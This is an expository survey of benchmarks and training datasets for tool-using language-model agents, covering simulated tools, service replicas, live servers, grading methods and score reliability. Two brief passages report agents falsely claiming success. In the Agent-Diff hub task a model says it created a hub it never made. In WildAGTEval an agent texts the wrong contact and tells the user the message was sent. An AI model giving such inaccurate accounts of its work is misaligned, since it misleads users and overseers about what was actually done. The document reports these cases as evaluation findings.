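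### Simulated tools and real ones

ToolAlpaca's test set has 100 cases with simulated tools and 114 with real services. GPT-4 graded both halves, using the tool documentation and a reference answer from a human annotator. It checked the procedure (the right calls, with no redundant ones) and the response (whether it satisfied the user), and an attempt passed overall only if both were correct. A human evaluation covered the simulated half only. The ToolAlpaca models in this table are Vicuna models after training on the 3,938 cases:

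| Model | Simulated tools, GPT-4's verdict | Simulated tools, human verdict | Real services, GPT-4's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.0% | 79.0% | 72.8% |
| ToolAlpaca-13B | 70.0% | 75.0% | 61.4% |
| ToolAlpaca-7B | 60.0% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 16.0% | 25.0% | 12.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.0% | 16.0% | 7.9% |

Training on simulated tools clearly helped with real ones, raising the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 12.3% to 61.4%. It's much less clear whether a model's score with simulated tools predicts its score with real ones. GPT-3.5 scored almost the same with both, while ToolAlpaca-13B scored 8.6 points lower with the real services. The margin of error on that drop is about 13 points because there were so few test cases.

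The two halves also contain different tasks. The simulated tools include a login service and a business dashboard, while the real services include ones for Chuck Norris jokes, cat pictures and fruit facts. If the real tasks were easier, switching to real responses could lower scores more than the comparison shows. A fairer test would send the same requests to a real service and to a simulation of it.

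The response scores suggest that real responses were harder to use. ToolAlpaca-7B's procedure score was nearly the same in both halves, at 63.0% and 63.2%, but its response score fell from 69.0% to 57.9%. GPT-3.5 and ToolAlpaca-13B also lost more on the response than on the procedure. Differences between the questions in the two halves could also have caused this.

Tang and colleagues cite the similarity between GPT-4's verdicts and human verdicts as support for machine grading. Both evaluations show a very large gain from training, but they differ on much smaller gaps. GPT-4 passed 60 of ToolAlpaca-7B's attempts and the human evaluation passed 73, so they disagreed on at least 13. GPT-4 put the larger ToolAlpaca model ten points ahead of the smaller one, compared with two points in the human evaluation. There were no human verdicts for the half of the attempts that used real services, so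 the comparison can't show whether GPT-4 graded those more harshly.

### How faithfully language models simulate tools

Reading simulated responses shows whether they look right, but not whether a working tool would have returned them. For *SynthTools* (2025), a framework for generating tools, people inspected some responses and a language-model judge assessed thousands more. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) instead checked simulations by running the tools' real code. It gave seven frontier models the full contents of a small database, the code of a tool and a call to it. The model had to write the tool's response and list every change to the data, and both had to match the result of the real code exactly.

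These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the better models, on 100 samples per row:

| Changes the call should make | Response exactly right | Resulting data exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 100% |
| 1 | 95% | 81% |
| 2 | 90% | 39% |
| 5 | 87% | 5% |
| 7 | 89% | 24% |

With five changes, none of the seven models got the data right in more than 6% of the samples. The rise at seven changes probably comes from repetitive updates, such as marking a week of consecutive dates as unavailable, which are easier than five unrelated ones. Even when the models reasoned before answering, they got only 19–25% of the state-changing calls right on the original 400 samples, compared with 10–23% without reasoning.

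It is a serious problem for a benchmark when a simulator returns the correct response but records the wrong data, because the agent gets a normal confirmation and has no reason to investigate. A later lookup may contradict the confirmation, or a final-state check may fail the agent for the simulator's mistake.

Exact matching is sometimes too strict. In one sample, a call had to update five fields, including the time of the last verification. Qwen3.5 identified all five but got the time wrong by 34 seconds, and it couldn't have determined the exact time without running the code. However, such values appear in only 23–28% of the failures with three or more changes. In other cases, the simulator was clearly wrong. When a call submitted three valid wildlife observations, Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for invalid latitudes, although the latitudes were valid. DeepSeek-V3.2 called them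 duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart.

It's unclear how far these results apply to simulators like ToolAlpaca. A made-up service has no program to contradict, so its responses only have to be plausible and consistent with each other. But Liu and colleagues gave the models the code and the complete data, which a simulator working from documentation doesn't have. The results are a strong argument against relying on a language model to keep the records in a task with several changes. The evidence for lookups is more mixed, because some of the mismatched responses differed only in format. The rubric in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) allows for this by rating format, facts, consistency with earlier calls and typical tool behavior separately.

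Another way to limit invention is to reuse real responses. The simulator that Lu and colleagues built for Firefly looks for a recorded call with the same meaning as the agent's and returns its recorded response. They found that 78.9% of the responses reaching the agent were byte-for-byte identical to real ones. Reusing responses keeps a returned share price, for example, consistent with the price in the answer key. But if none of the similar recorded calls has the same meaning, the agent gets an error, even if the real service would have answered. *ParaAgent* (2026) describes a more permissive simulator for training. It also reuses recorded responses, but a model trained on 241,949 real request-response pairs writes the missing ones.

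### AppWorld: a small world in code

A simulated tool built as a program with a database keeps a record of earlier actions, such as a refund. AppWorld, which took 14 months to program, simulates nine everyday apps, including shopping, messaging and notes. According to *ProST* (2025), it has 457 functions and 101 database tables, with about 370,000 rows on the lives of around 100 fictional people. The agent writes code that calls the functions, so it can use loops and conditions to work through a long list of messages or purchases.

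The 750 tasks are based on 250 scenarios and involve an average of 1.8 apps and 9.8 calls each. The normal test set has 168 tasks. The challenge set has 417, with apps and functions that don't appear in the training tasks. The remaining 165 tasks are for training and validation.

Each AppWorld task comes with handwritten tests of the final database. If the task is to pay a friend back for dinner, the tests could check that the right person received the right amount and that the agent made no other payment. According to Steel.dev, which keeps a registry of benchmarks, the tests accept different solutions and check for unintended changes.

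In a simulated environment, an agent can spend money, read private messages and delete files without harming anyone, and the next agent starts from the same data. Tests check that the simulated apps work as their programmers intended, but they can't show that a commercial app would behave the same way. A real shop may limit the number of calls per minute or take a day to process a refund, but the agent will encounter this in the simulation only if a programmer included it. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a task can run properly in a simulated environment even when the environment's functions or workflows differ from the real ones.

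GPT-4o, the best model when AppWorld came out in 2024, solved about 49% of the normal tasks. The top result on Wizwand's *Agentic Tool-use on AppWorld Normal*, from April 2026, is 89.3%, or 150 of the 168 tasks, which leaves little room to separate the best agents. Scores depend on the whole agent, not just its language model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page, which uses results from the public leaderboard, lists Qwen3-14B at 73% and GPT-4.1 at 62%. Qwen3-14B is a small model, so its lead probably comes from training on similar tasks or from a better program around it.

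*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) has 76 executable tools for flights, hotels, restaurants and other services. Its city and attraction data come from Wikipedia, and most of the rest is synthetic. An attempt passes only if it includes every reference call, with the same arguments and output, so the grader has the weaknesses of call matching even though the tools run. Gemma 4 31B passed all three attempts on 41.1% of the tasks, compared with 34.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.0% for GPT-5.4. Another Gemma 4 model played the customer in every conversation, which may have helped the Gemma agents.

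### Agent-Diff: copying commercial services

Agent-Diff uses replicas of commercial services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) instead of invented apps. The agent addresses its commands to the real services, and the sandbox redirects them to the replicas.

Pysklo and colleagues don't try to copy everything a service can do. They treat a service as a function f that takes a request r and the current state S, and returns a new state and a response. The replica, f̂, should satisfy

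f(r, S) = f̂(r, S) for every state S and every request r in R*,

where R* contains only the requests that the tasks use. A calendar replica therefore doesn't need to support video calls if no task involves one. The tasks cover 108 endpoints, the addresses at which a service offers its individual operations. Restricting the copy like this makes the project feasible, but an agent may try something its designers didn't expect. If it uses a legitimate endpoint that the replica lacks, it gets an error that the real service wouldn't have returned.

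Pysklo and colleagues based the replicas mostly on public specifications and official software libraries. To test them, they sent identical requests to each replica and its production service, then compared the field names, data types, pagination and error codes in the responses. They also had a language model send faulty and unusual requests to the production services to find undocumented errors, which they added to the replicas.

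This is a weaker test than the equation requires. Two calendars can return lists with identical fields but different events, or report success in the same format after making different changes. Pysklo and colleagues don't give an agreement rate for the checks, so it's hard to say how close the copies are.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, did measure such a rate for their copy of Lark, a workplace app. They made valid and deliberately invalid calls to the real app with test accounts, recorded the responses, and had a language model write code that behaved the same way. They then compared the code with the real app on 25 successful and 25 failed calls, each time starting from the same data:

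| Basis of the copy | Agreement on success or failure | Valid calls wrongly rejected | Invalid calls wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 58% | 13 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Documentation and recorded calls | 94% | 2 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the copy based on documentation alone was barely useful. It often enforced rules that the app doesn't have. The 94% is much better, but it comes from one app and measures only whether a call succeeds, not whether the response is identical. It would also be too high if any of the 50 calls were among the recordings used to write the code. Agent-Diff's replicas aren't directly comparable, because Pysklo and colleagues also consulted the production services. Still, a test like this one would be more informative than comparing field names.

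### Results on the replicas

Agent-Diff has 48 tasks for Box, 59 for Slack, 57 for Linear and 60 for Google Calendar. The shortest possible solution takes 5.3 calls on average and 24 at most. In 147 of the 224 tasks, the agent has to look up identifiers that the request leaves out. These are the results without any documentation, based on three attempts per task:

| Model | Score | Tasks fully completed |
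|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1 | 76% |
| Devstral 2512 | 86.0 | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.2 | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 75.4 | 64% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.9 | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.8 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.5 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38.0 | 29% |

These are all relatively inexpensive models, so the table doesn't show what the best models of 2026 can do. The ranking in the middle of the table is also doubtful. The overall score should be a weighted average of the scores for the four services, with the same weights for every model. Grok's figures are possible only if Slack and Calendar together make up at least 80% of the weight, but Qwen's require Linear alone to make up more than half. Missing attempts might explain the discrepancy. The completion rates don't depend on these weights, so they are the safer basis for comparison.

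### Remembering an API or reading about it

Copying well-known services creates another problem, because models may remember from training how to use them. Pysklo and colleagues tested this by repeating the tasks with documentation for the relevant service, and again with documentation for all four services.

With the relevant documentation, agents fully completed 7.0 percentage points more tasks on average. The gain was 14.0 points for Box, 8.4 for Calendar, 6.3 for Linear and 0.5 for Slack. The average score rose by 2.4 points, too little to rule out chance. Documentation for all four services raised the completion rate by a similar 6.8 points, but the extra text seemed to distract some models. GPT-OSS-120B's score on the Linear tasks fell by 14.9 points.

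In July 2025, Box introduced endpoints for "hubs", which are shared collections of files. Most of the tested models had finished training by then, so they couldn't have learned about these endpoints. Giving models the relevant documentation raised the average score by 19.0 points on the 13 hub tasks and by 3.4 on the other 35 Box tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 31.9 points on the hub tasks and lost 1.0 on the others. When Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted one hub task without documentation, it tried an older feature for collections and then reported success without having created the hub. With the documentation, it used the right endpoints and completed the task.

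Thirteen tasks is a small sample, and Gemini 3 Flash showed the opposite pattern, gaining more on the older features. But the average difference is large, and memory of the APIs from training is a plausible explanation. A high score on Agent-Diff without documentation is therefore weak evidence that an agent could use a company's private API, which no model will have seen in training. The hub tasks with documentation are a better guide to that ability.

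The replicas are based on specifications from January and February 2026. If Box changes an endpoint, an agent that has learned the new version could make a call that works on the real service but fails in the sandbox.

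## Live servers, changing answers and API failures

A benchmark that calls real services doesn't need to maintain copies of them, but the services can change or disappear, and the correct answers can change too. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolBench, which gave agents access to 16,464 endpoints from the RapidAPI marketplace. That was far more than anyone could have programmed by hand, but within a year many of the endpoints no longer worked.

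### What happened to ToolBench

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to ToolBench's endpoints and sorted the responses by keyword:

| Result | Endpoints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 7,311 | 44.4% |
| Error in ToolBench's own files | 4,247 | 25.8% |
| No connection, including timeouts and rate limits | 2,426 | 14.7% |
| Not authorized | 1,058 | 6.4% |
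| Problem with a parameter | 591 | 3.6% |
| Endpoint not found | 583 | 3.5% |
| Other error | 248 | 1.5% |

More than half of the endpoints failed, most commonly because of a mistake in how ToolBench had processed the documentation, which Guo and colleagues corrected. Without that mistake, up to 70% might have worked. Some of the timeouts may have been temporary, and GPT-4 Turbo may have caused some of the parameter problems. The 44.4% success rate therefore doesn't measure how quickly commercial services stop working, although an agent can't use a broken endpoint whatever the cause.

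Guo and colleagues also reran some of the original tests. ToolLLaMA, a model trained on ToolBench's data, fell from 57.0% to 34.0% with a search method that backtracks after a dead end, and from 25.0% to 15.0% without it. GPT-3.5 fell by 1.3 and 6.3 points, but those drops could be due to chance, because the model's score varied by 6 to 8.5 points across three identical runs.

ToolBench's grader was also flawed. GPT-3.5 first judged whether a task was solvable, and any attempt at a task it judged unsolvable passed automatically. In one run of 200 tasks, the pass rate was 50.5%, but only 17 answers were judged successful. About two thirds of the passes came from the 68 tasks judged unsolvable.

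### Stable scores from a cache and a simulator

StableToolBench puts a server between the agent and RapidAPI. It handles each call as follows:

1. It looks in a cache for an earlier call to the same endpoint with the same arguments, and returns the recorded response if there is one.
2. Otherwise, it calls the real service.
3. If the service fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response, based on the documentation and up to five recorded examples.
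4. The server saves the new response in the cache.

Guo and colleagues also used GPT-4 Turbo as the grader and kept only the 765 of 1,100 tasks that a panel of three language models judged solvable. To test the new server, they disabled half of the tools that still worked. GPT-4's score with backtracking hardly changed, from 69.7% to 69.9%.

This stability made the benchmark somewhat less realistic. Guo and colleagues argue that a simulated weather service only has to return a reasonable temperature, not the real one. The simulator did well by that standard. Three annotators compared simulated responses with real ones from 70 services, and more often picked the simulated one as realistic. But a benchmark that accepts any reasonable temperature can't check whether the agent's answer was true.

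The simulator also hides failures. It prompts GPT-4 Turbo to leave the error field empty and to write something useful even if the recorded examples are mostly errors. An agent that sends a bad argument may therefore get a helpful response where the real service would have rejected the call. The cache does preserve some real errors.

How often an agent gets a recorded response depends on which agents ran before it. The final cache covered about 97% of calls by the older GPT models and 76–91% of calls by two newer ones. An earlier version, with 92% as many entries, covered only about 35% of calls for all of these models. The entries added last probably came from very similar runs, so an agent that works differently would rely much more on the real services and the simulator.

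A grader that gives the same verdict each time can still be wrong. In a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts matched human labels 74% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-3.5.

OpenAI could also change GPT-4 Turbo, which would change the simulated services. A follow-up, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), instead uses a model trained to imitate more than 7,000 real APIs.

Kim, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2024), in *SEAL*, also found ToolBench highly unstable. Their server uses GPT-4 to simulate every response instead of calling the real services, and caches each response for later agents. They accept that the simulator may make things up, because they consider repeatable responses essential for a benchmark.

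In one test on ToolBench queries, GPT-4 Turbo got 44% of the arguments right, but a language-model judge passed 76% of its answers. Arguments had to match exactly to count as right, which explains some of the gap. A simulator that returns plausible data for a wrong argument would also widen the gap.

### Keeping the answer key current

A benchmark that checks whether answers are true must update its ground truth when the correct answers change. MCP-Atlas avoids this by using only questions with stable answers. Two other benchmarks from August 2025 look up the correct answer again for each test.

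Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Universe*, wrote 231 tasks for 11 MCP servers with 133 tools, including Google Maps, GitHub and Yahoo Finance. They grade with 84 small programs:

- Four check the format of the answer.
- 32 compare it with a fixed value, such as a historical share price.
- 48 get the current value when they run, such as the number of open issues in a GitHub repository.

*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) runs a second agent alongside the one being tested. Each of its 101 tasks has a plan that specifies the tool calls, their arguments and the code for processing the results. The plans average 5.4 calls, and experts spent about 120 hours revising them. During a test, GPT-4.1 carries out the plan while the tested agent works on the request without seeing the plan. Another instance of GPT-4.1 then compares the two results and gives a score from 1 to 5, and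 only a 5 counts as a success.

One task in MCP-Universe asks for the price of the cheapest direct economy flight from Singapore to Beijing in five days' time, avoiding Daxing airport. Suppose the fare rises from $210 to $225 at 10:05. The agent looks it up at 10:02 and answers $210, which is correct at that moment. With an exact comparison, the verdict depends on when the benchmark looked:

| Source of the expected answer | Time of lookup | Expected answer | Verdict |
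|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer key | A month earlier | $180 | Fail |
| Lookup during grading | 10:09 | $225 | Fail |
| Reference plan running alongside | 10:03 | $210 | Pass |

Running the reference plan alongside the tested agent works better here because their lookups are only a minute apart. But starting them together doesn't guarantee that they search at the same time. If the tested agent had spent longer planning and searched at 10:07, it would have answered $225. It would then have passed the check during grading but failed against the reference plan.

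The risk depends on the delay between the lookups. If a fare changes at random, once every two hours on average, the chance of a change within t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/120).

The figure is 0.8% for a one-minute delay and 5.7% for a seven-minute delay. Slow agents are at a disadvantage if the reference lookup runs at the start, and fast agents are if it runs at the end.

Accepting small differences helps when the answer is a number. Luo and colleagues' check for an investment task allows an error of 50 cents. This doesn't work for lists of items selected by price. One task in LiveMCP-101 asks for every Airbnb that costs $150–160 a night and is within a 12-minute walk of a basketball arena. If a listing goes from $159 to $161 between the reference search and the agent's search, it appears in only one list and the answers don't match. A safer method would be to run the reference before and after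 the attempt, and to repeat the attempt if the two reference results differ.

### A current answer can still be wrong

Looking up the answer again doesn't correct a mistake in the lookup. In another LiveMCP-101 task, the user asks for the first five YouTube results for "AI-generated art tools". The plan printed in the paper uses the search term "AI art generator tutorial" instead. If the benchmark uses the plan as printed, an agent that uses the user's exact search term could get different videos and fail.

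The service can also fail during grading. One of Luo and colleagues' published grading programs requests a list of a repository's branches from GitHub. If GitHub returns an error, the program reports that the branches don't exist, and the agent fails the task even if the outage began after it had finished.

It's hard to tell how much these problems affect the scores. In MCP-Universe, models don't do consistently better or worse on checks with changing answers than on those with fixed answers. GPT-5 passed 66% of the changing checks and 62% of the fixed ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 passed 55% and 62%. Price changes and outages are therefore unlikely to cause most of the failures. For LiveMCP-101, Yin and colleagues had experts grade six models' results on a sample of 30 tasks. The experts agreed closely with the judge on the final results (a weighted kappa above 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement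 and 0 is chance). But they followed the same scoring guide and judge prompts, so this is mainly evidence that the judge compares answers well, not that the reference answers are right.

### Real software with a controlled start

A benchmark can also use the real software but fill it with its own data. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPMark*, did this for 127 tasks in five environments. Notion and GitHub run as the companies' own online services. The other three are local: a file system, a PostgreSQL database and a web browser that visits test pages. Each task works like this:

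1. The benchmark sets up a prepared starting state, such as a Notion workspace built from a popular template or a GitHub repository with a realistic history.
2. The agent calls tools until it gives a final response, with a limit of 100 turns.
3. A script checks the final state. The scripts average 210 lines.
4. The benchmark restores the starting state for the next attempt.

The data can't change between attempts unless the agent changes it, so the designers can write the expected result in advance. Real software also returns its own errors, so nobody has to imitate them. But a company can still change an online service. Each task also took an expert three to five hours to write, even with help from language models. Experts spent part of that time altering the final state by hand to check that the script could detect both success and failure.

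With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 completed 52.6% of the tasks on an average attempt and 33.9% on all four attempts. Wu and colleagues report that models generally do better with local software, and suggest this is because developers can produce training data for it more easily. Grok 4 fits this pattern well, scoring 58.3% on PostgreSQL and only 2.7% on Notion. GPT-5 fits it less clearly, because it did best on PostgreSQL (76.2%) but scored higher on GitHub (47.8%) than on the local browser tasks (43.0%). The tasks also differ between environments, so lower scores could come from harder tasks rather than unfamiliar tools.

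*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), usually called Toolathlon, covers a wider range of software, with 32 applications and 604 tools. When the benchmark was released in October 2025, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks.

The other three papers have several models in common, including these:

| Model | MCP-Universe | LiveMCP-101 | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 58.4% | 52.6% |
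| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.4% | 37.6% | 28.2% |
| o3 | 26.4% | 46.5% | 25.4% |

GPT-5 leads on all three benchmarks, but o3 is well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 on LiveMCP-101 and slightly behind it on the other two. The scores come from the original 2025 papers. They are useful for comparing the benchmarks, but much stronger models have come out since.

### Real servers and realistic tasks

A low score on real servers doesn't necessarily mean that agents fail at ordinary requests, because the benchmark's designers may have deliberately made the tasks difficult. Luo and colleagues replaced any task that a model could easily do without tools, or could consistently solve with them in five tries. Wu and colleagues repeatedly revised their tasks to make them harder, for example by requiring more steps or information that was more difficult to find, and the finished requests average 289 words.

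In the basketball task from LiveMCP-101, a father wants to take his son to a game. The only clue to the team, the Toronto Raptors, is that a Spielberg science-fiction film inspired its name. The task's Airbnb search is realistic, but few parents would ask for it without naming the team.

Selecting hard tasks is a reasonable way to tell strong models apart, but the selection means that GPT-5's 43.7% on MCP-Universe can't be used to estimate how often the model would succeed with ordinary requests to the same servers.

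The agent program also affects scores. On MCP-Universe, o3's score rose from 26.4% to 31.6% when Luo and colleagues replaced their standard program with OpenAI's. Some failures had little to do with the servers, since o3 failed more than a quarter of the format checks. Adding unrelated servers, for a total of 94 tools, lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score on the map tasks from 22% to 11%, a difference of only five tasks.

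Live servers also don't reliably test how an agent copes with failures. If a service goes down while one agent is working, that agent faces a problem the others don't. To compare agents fairly, researchers have to cause the same failures for all of them, which is much easier with tools they control.

### WildAGTEval: awkward tools

*Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) introduces WildAGTEval, a benchmark with 86 programmed functions for tasks such as controlling devices, sending messages and finding recipes. Its 300 conversations require 3,525 calls. The researchers added eight kinds of complication that occur in real APIs, and measured four of them separately by comparing the accuracy of an agent's calls with and without each one. These are averages for ten models:

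| Complication | Without it | With it | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant results, such as sponsored entries | 59.8% | 47.0% | 12.8 |
| Unusual format rules, such as "UPS-16" instead of "16" | 66.3% | 58.5% | 7.8 |
| Functions with similar names but different purposes | 48.0% | 43.4% | 4.6 |
| Notices attached to a successful response | 75.3% | 73.4% | 1.9 |

Irrelevant results lower the score by 12.8 points from the original 59.8%, a drop of 21%. The paper reports a 27.3% drop because it divides the 12.8 points by the lower score.

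In one conversation, a user asks for quick recipes, and the agent correctly leaves the sponsored ones out of its list. When the user then asks for details of the fifth and seventh recipes on the list, the agent fetches two sponsored recipes instead.

When several complications build up over a conversation, accuracy falls by 34.3% on average and by up to 63.2%. If the researchers calculated these figures in the same way, the drops relative to the starting scores are about 26% and 39%. The baseline in this test already includes two other complications, ambiguous documentation and functions that only work after another call, so the test doesn't measure their effects separately.

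The remaining two complications are errors. A language-model judge scored the agents' reactions to them from 1 to 5. Seven models averaged 3.72 when a system failed completely and 2.77 when the error message included a hint for working around the problem. The scores understate how serious the worst reactions were. One user wanted to text the last person who had messaged her, but the tool would only retrieve recent messages. The agent could have asked for fewer messages, but it texted the first person in her contacts and told the user it had sent the message.

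### ToolBench-X: failures with a way out

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolBench-X, a benchmark with 1,106 tasks and 4,956 Python tools, all written by a language model. It is unrelated to ToolBench's collection of live services. The researchers built a fault into the tools for each task, then used a program and human reviewers to make sure that the agent could still reach the correct answer.

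| Fault | Example | Average accuracy of 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The right value comes back with an added unit | 58% |
| Specification drift | A field's name differs from the documentation | 42% |
| Execution failure | The tool times out | 33% |
| Conflict between sources | Two tools return inconsistent evidence | 32% |
| Invocation error | Software between the agent and the tool drops an argument | 26% |

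These percentages are accuracies, not drops, and each fault affects a different set of tasks, so some of the variation may come from the tasks themselves. In an invocation error, as Tian and colleagues define it, the agent's intended call is right but something else garbles it. The low score for these errors is therefore better evidence that agents don't notice the garbling than that they are weak at generating correct calls, which is how Tian and colleagues interpret it.

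Together, the faults lowered five models' scores by roughly 35 to 50 points compared with the original tools, on a sample of 200 tasks. On the full benchmark, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite had the best overall score, 51.3%, compared with 45.3% for GPT-5.4 and 41.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why agents failed, Tian and colleagues had them retry the failed tasks with either ten extra rounds of interaction or a short explanation of the fault. The extra rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points, and the explanation raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 52% with the extra rounds and 84% with the explanation. So the agents could often work around a fault once they knew what it was. After a first error, they most often called the same tool again, which can fix a timeout but not a renamed field.

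In real use, nobody tells an agent that it has failed, let alone why. The 84% therefore shows how much a better diagnosis could help, not how well the agent would do on its own. Developers can provide some of that help by writing error messages that explain the problem.

### What live tests leave out

An agent can look up flights on a live site repeatedly, but each purchase would cost money. The travel tasks that Luo and colleagues show therefore only require the agent to find a price. MCP-Atlas excludes all actions that change data. MCPMark lets agents edit real Notion pages and GitHub repositories, but the content belongs to the benchmark and can be restored, unlike a message that a stranger has already read.

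Private accounts are also difficult to test on, because their contents are personal. A realistic test of an email assistant would need years of someone's correspondence, which few people would give to researchers and even fewer would publish. A test account filled from a template is safe to share, but it probably has fewer half-finished conversations, duplicate contacts and forgotten files than a real one.

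Services that require credentials also make a test harder to repeat. Everyone who runs it needs an account, perhaps a paid one, and accounts may differ in their permissions and limits. Even with the shared key that ToolBench provided, Guo and colleagues were refused access to 1,058 endpoints. Toucan, the training dataset, leaves out servers that need outside credentials, which makes data collection easier but excludes much of what a company would want an agent to use.

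## Training datasets built on the same designs

The training datasets APIGen-MT and Toucan use the same kinds of tools and graders as the benchmarks. A model trained with a benchmark's tools can improve on that benchmark without improving elsewhere, so these datasets affect how to interpret benchmark scores.

### APIGen-MT: the expected result comes first

A language model that writes a whole customer conversation in one go can make a mistake in any turn, and later turns build on it. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore start with a "blueprint", a task together with its expected result. For the broken kettle, it might look like this:

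```json
{
  "instruction": "Your kettle arrived broken. You want your money back and want to know how much you will get. You don't remember the order number.",
  "actions": [{ "name": "refund_order", "arguments": { "order_id": "A-17" } }],
  "outputs": ["39.00"]
}
```

The process has six steps:

1. A program arranges the tools in a graph. An arrow leads from one tool to another if the second may need the first one's output and the shop's policy allows both in the same task, as with `find_orders` and `refund_order`. Random walks through the graph select tools that belong together. The blueprint mainly lists actions that change data, so the agent can look things up however it likes.
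2. A language model receives these actions with some policy rules, database records, a customer persona and example tasks, and writes the blueprint.
3. A program runs the listed actions in τ-bench's environment and records what changes. It also runs the policy as a set of unit tests, small programs that each check one rule. One might reject a refund for an order that hasn't arrived.
4. A committee of language models compares the recorded changes with the instruction and votes on whether the task is correct, complete, satisfying and creative.
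5. If a task fails, another prompt summarizes the objections, and the generator revises the task up to three times in retail and five in airline.
6. A simulated user receives the instruction and talks to GPT-4o, which has the tools. The conversation enters the dataset only if the final state and the required outputs match the blueprint.

For longer tasks, Prabhakar and colleagues join approved blueprints that share a persona. They rerun the policy tests on the combined actions because two valid tasks can conflict, for example by returning and cancelling the same order. A model then writes one new request that covers both tasks.

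The feedback in step 5 raised the share of tasks that passed from 28% to 70%. The conversations had a 67% success rate, so a little under half of the proposed tasks produced a usable conversation, if the 70% and 67% are both shares of tasks. Tasks that GPT-4o couldn't solve dropped out, which tilts the dataset towards easier ones.

Prabhakar and colleagues also had the simulated user draft four messages, score them against its instructions and send the best one. When they tried this user on τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o's average over five runs rose from 62.8% to 67.0%, and the variance fell from 11.1 to 2.6.

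The filter in step 6 has the same gaps as τ-bench's own grader, so a conversation in which GPT-4o never asks for confirmation can become a training example. *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, that an agent can act on information it hasn't seen in a conversation that still counts as successful. Hu and colleagues train only on calls whose identifiers appear earlier in the visible conversation. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average over three benchmarks from 65.2% to 68.0%, but each version had a single run, and they treat gains of this size as only an indication.

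### What a gain on τ-bench shows

Prabhakar and colleagues used the data to train the xLAM-2 models, which have 1 to 70 billion parameters. These are some of their scores from April 2025:

| Model | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline | BFCL v3 overall | BFCL v3 multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-70b | 67.1% | 45.2% | 78.2% | 75.1% |
| xLAM-2-32b | 64.3% | 45.0% | 75.8% | 66.4% |
| xLAM-2-8b | 58.2% | 35.2% | 72.8% | 69.3% |
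| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 43.0% | 69.6% | 41.0% |

Llama 3.1 70B scored only 50.4% in retail and 26.0% in airline. The two larger xLAM-2 models also beat GPT-4o, which played the agent in their training conversations. This was possible because the filter kept only the conversations in which GPT-4o succeeded.

The training tasks use τ-bench's retail and airline tools, policies and data, so a higher τ-bench score shows that a model has become better at handling new requests in settings it was trained on. This is what a company wants if it trains an agent for its own tools, and coming close to GPT-4o is an achievement for an 8-billion-parameter model. But the score is weak evidence that the model would do well at another company with unfamiliar tools and different refund rules.

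BFCL has different tools, so the gain there looks like better evidence of a general skill. The 70-billion-parameter model led the leaderboard at the time, mostly because of its multi-turn score. On single calls to functions contributed by users, it scored 72.6%, behind GPT-4o's 79.7%. However, the training also included separate function-calling data and conversations from other domains, so these scores can't show how much APIGen-MT contributed.

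Overlap with τ-bench can also spread from one dataset to another. The *ToolMind Technical Report* (2025) lists APIGen-MT and 12,882 samples from τ-bench's training set among ToolMind's data, and reports scores on τ-bench and τ²-bench. A developer who trains on ToolMind is therefore training on τ-bench's domains, perhaps without realizing it.

### Toucan: real tools and no answer key

For Toucan, Xu and colleagues collected the specifications of about 2,800 MCP servers in June 2025. Removing those that they couldn't reach remotely or that needed outside credentials left 871. They then tried the tools with test questions and dropped servers that returned errors, which left 495 servers with more than 2,000 tools. The trajectories came about as follows:

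1. Five open-weight models wrote tasks that need up to three tools, sometimes from different servers.
2. One of the five, Kimi-K2, rated each task from 1 to 5 on six scales: how difficult the tools are to choose, whether other tools would do, the quality of the question, its realism, how stable the answer is and how "verifiable" it is.
3. Three models attempted the tasks, and the tools really ran.
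4. A program discarded attempts that made no tool calls or got failed responses, and recorded whether the agent used the intended tools in the intended order. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the three models from step 3, rated how complete and concise each attempt was.

Xu and colleagues then added tasks that the available tools can't solve, variations with new personas or constraints, and multi-turn conversations, for a total of about 1.5 million trajectories.

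"Verifiable" means something different here than it does for τ-bench. Kimi-K2 gives a question a 5 if simple rules or an exact match could check the answer, and a 1 if checking would need extensive human judgment. There is no reference answer, so a question about the distance between two cities can get a 5 even if the trajectory contains the wrong distance.

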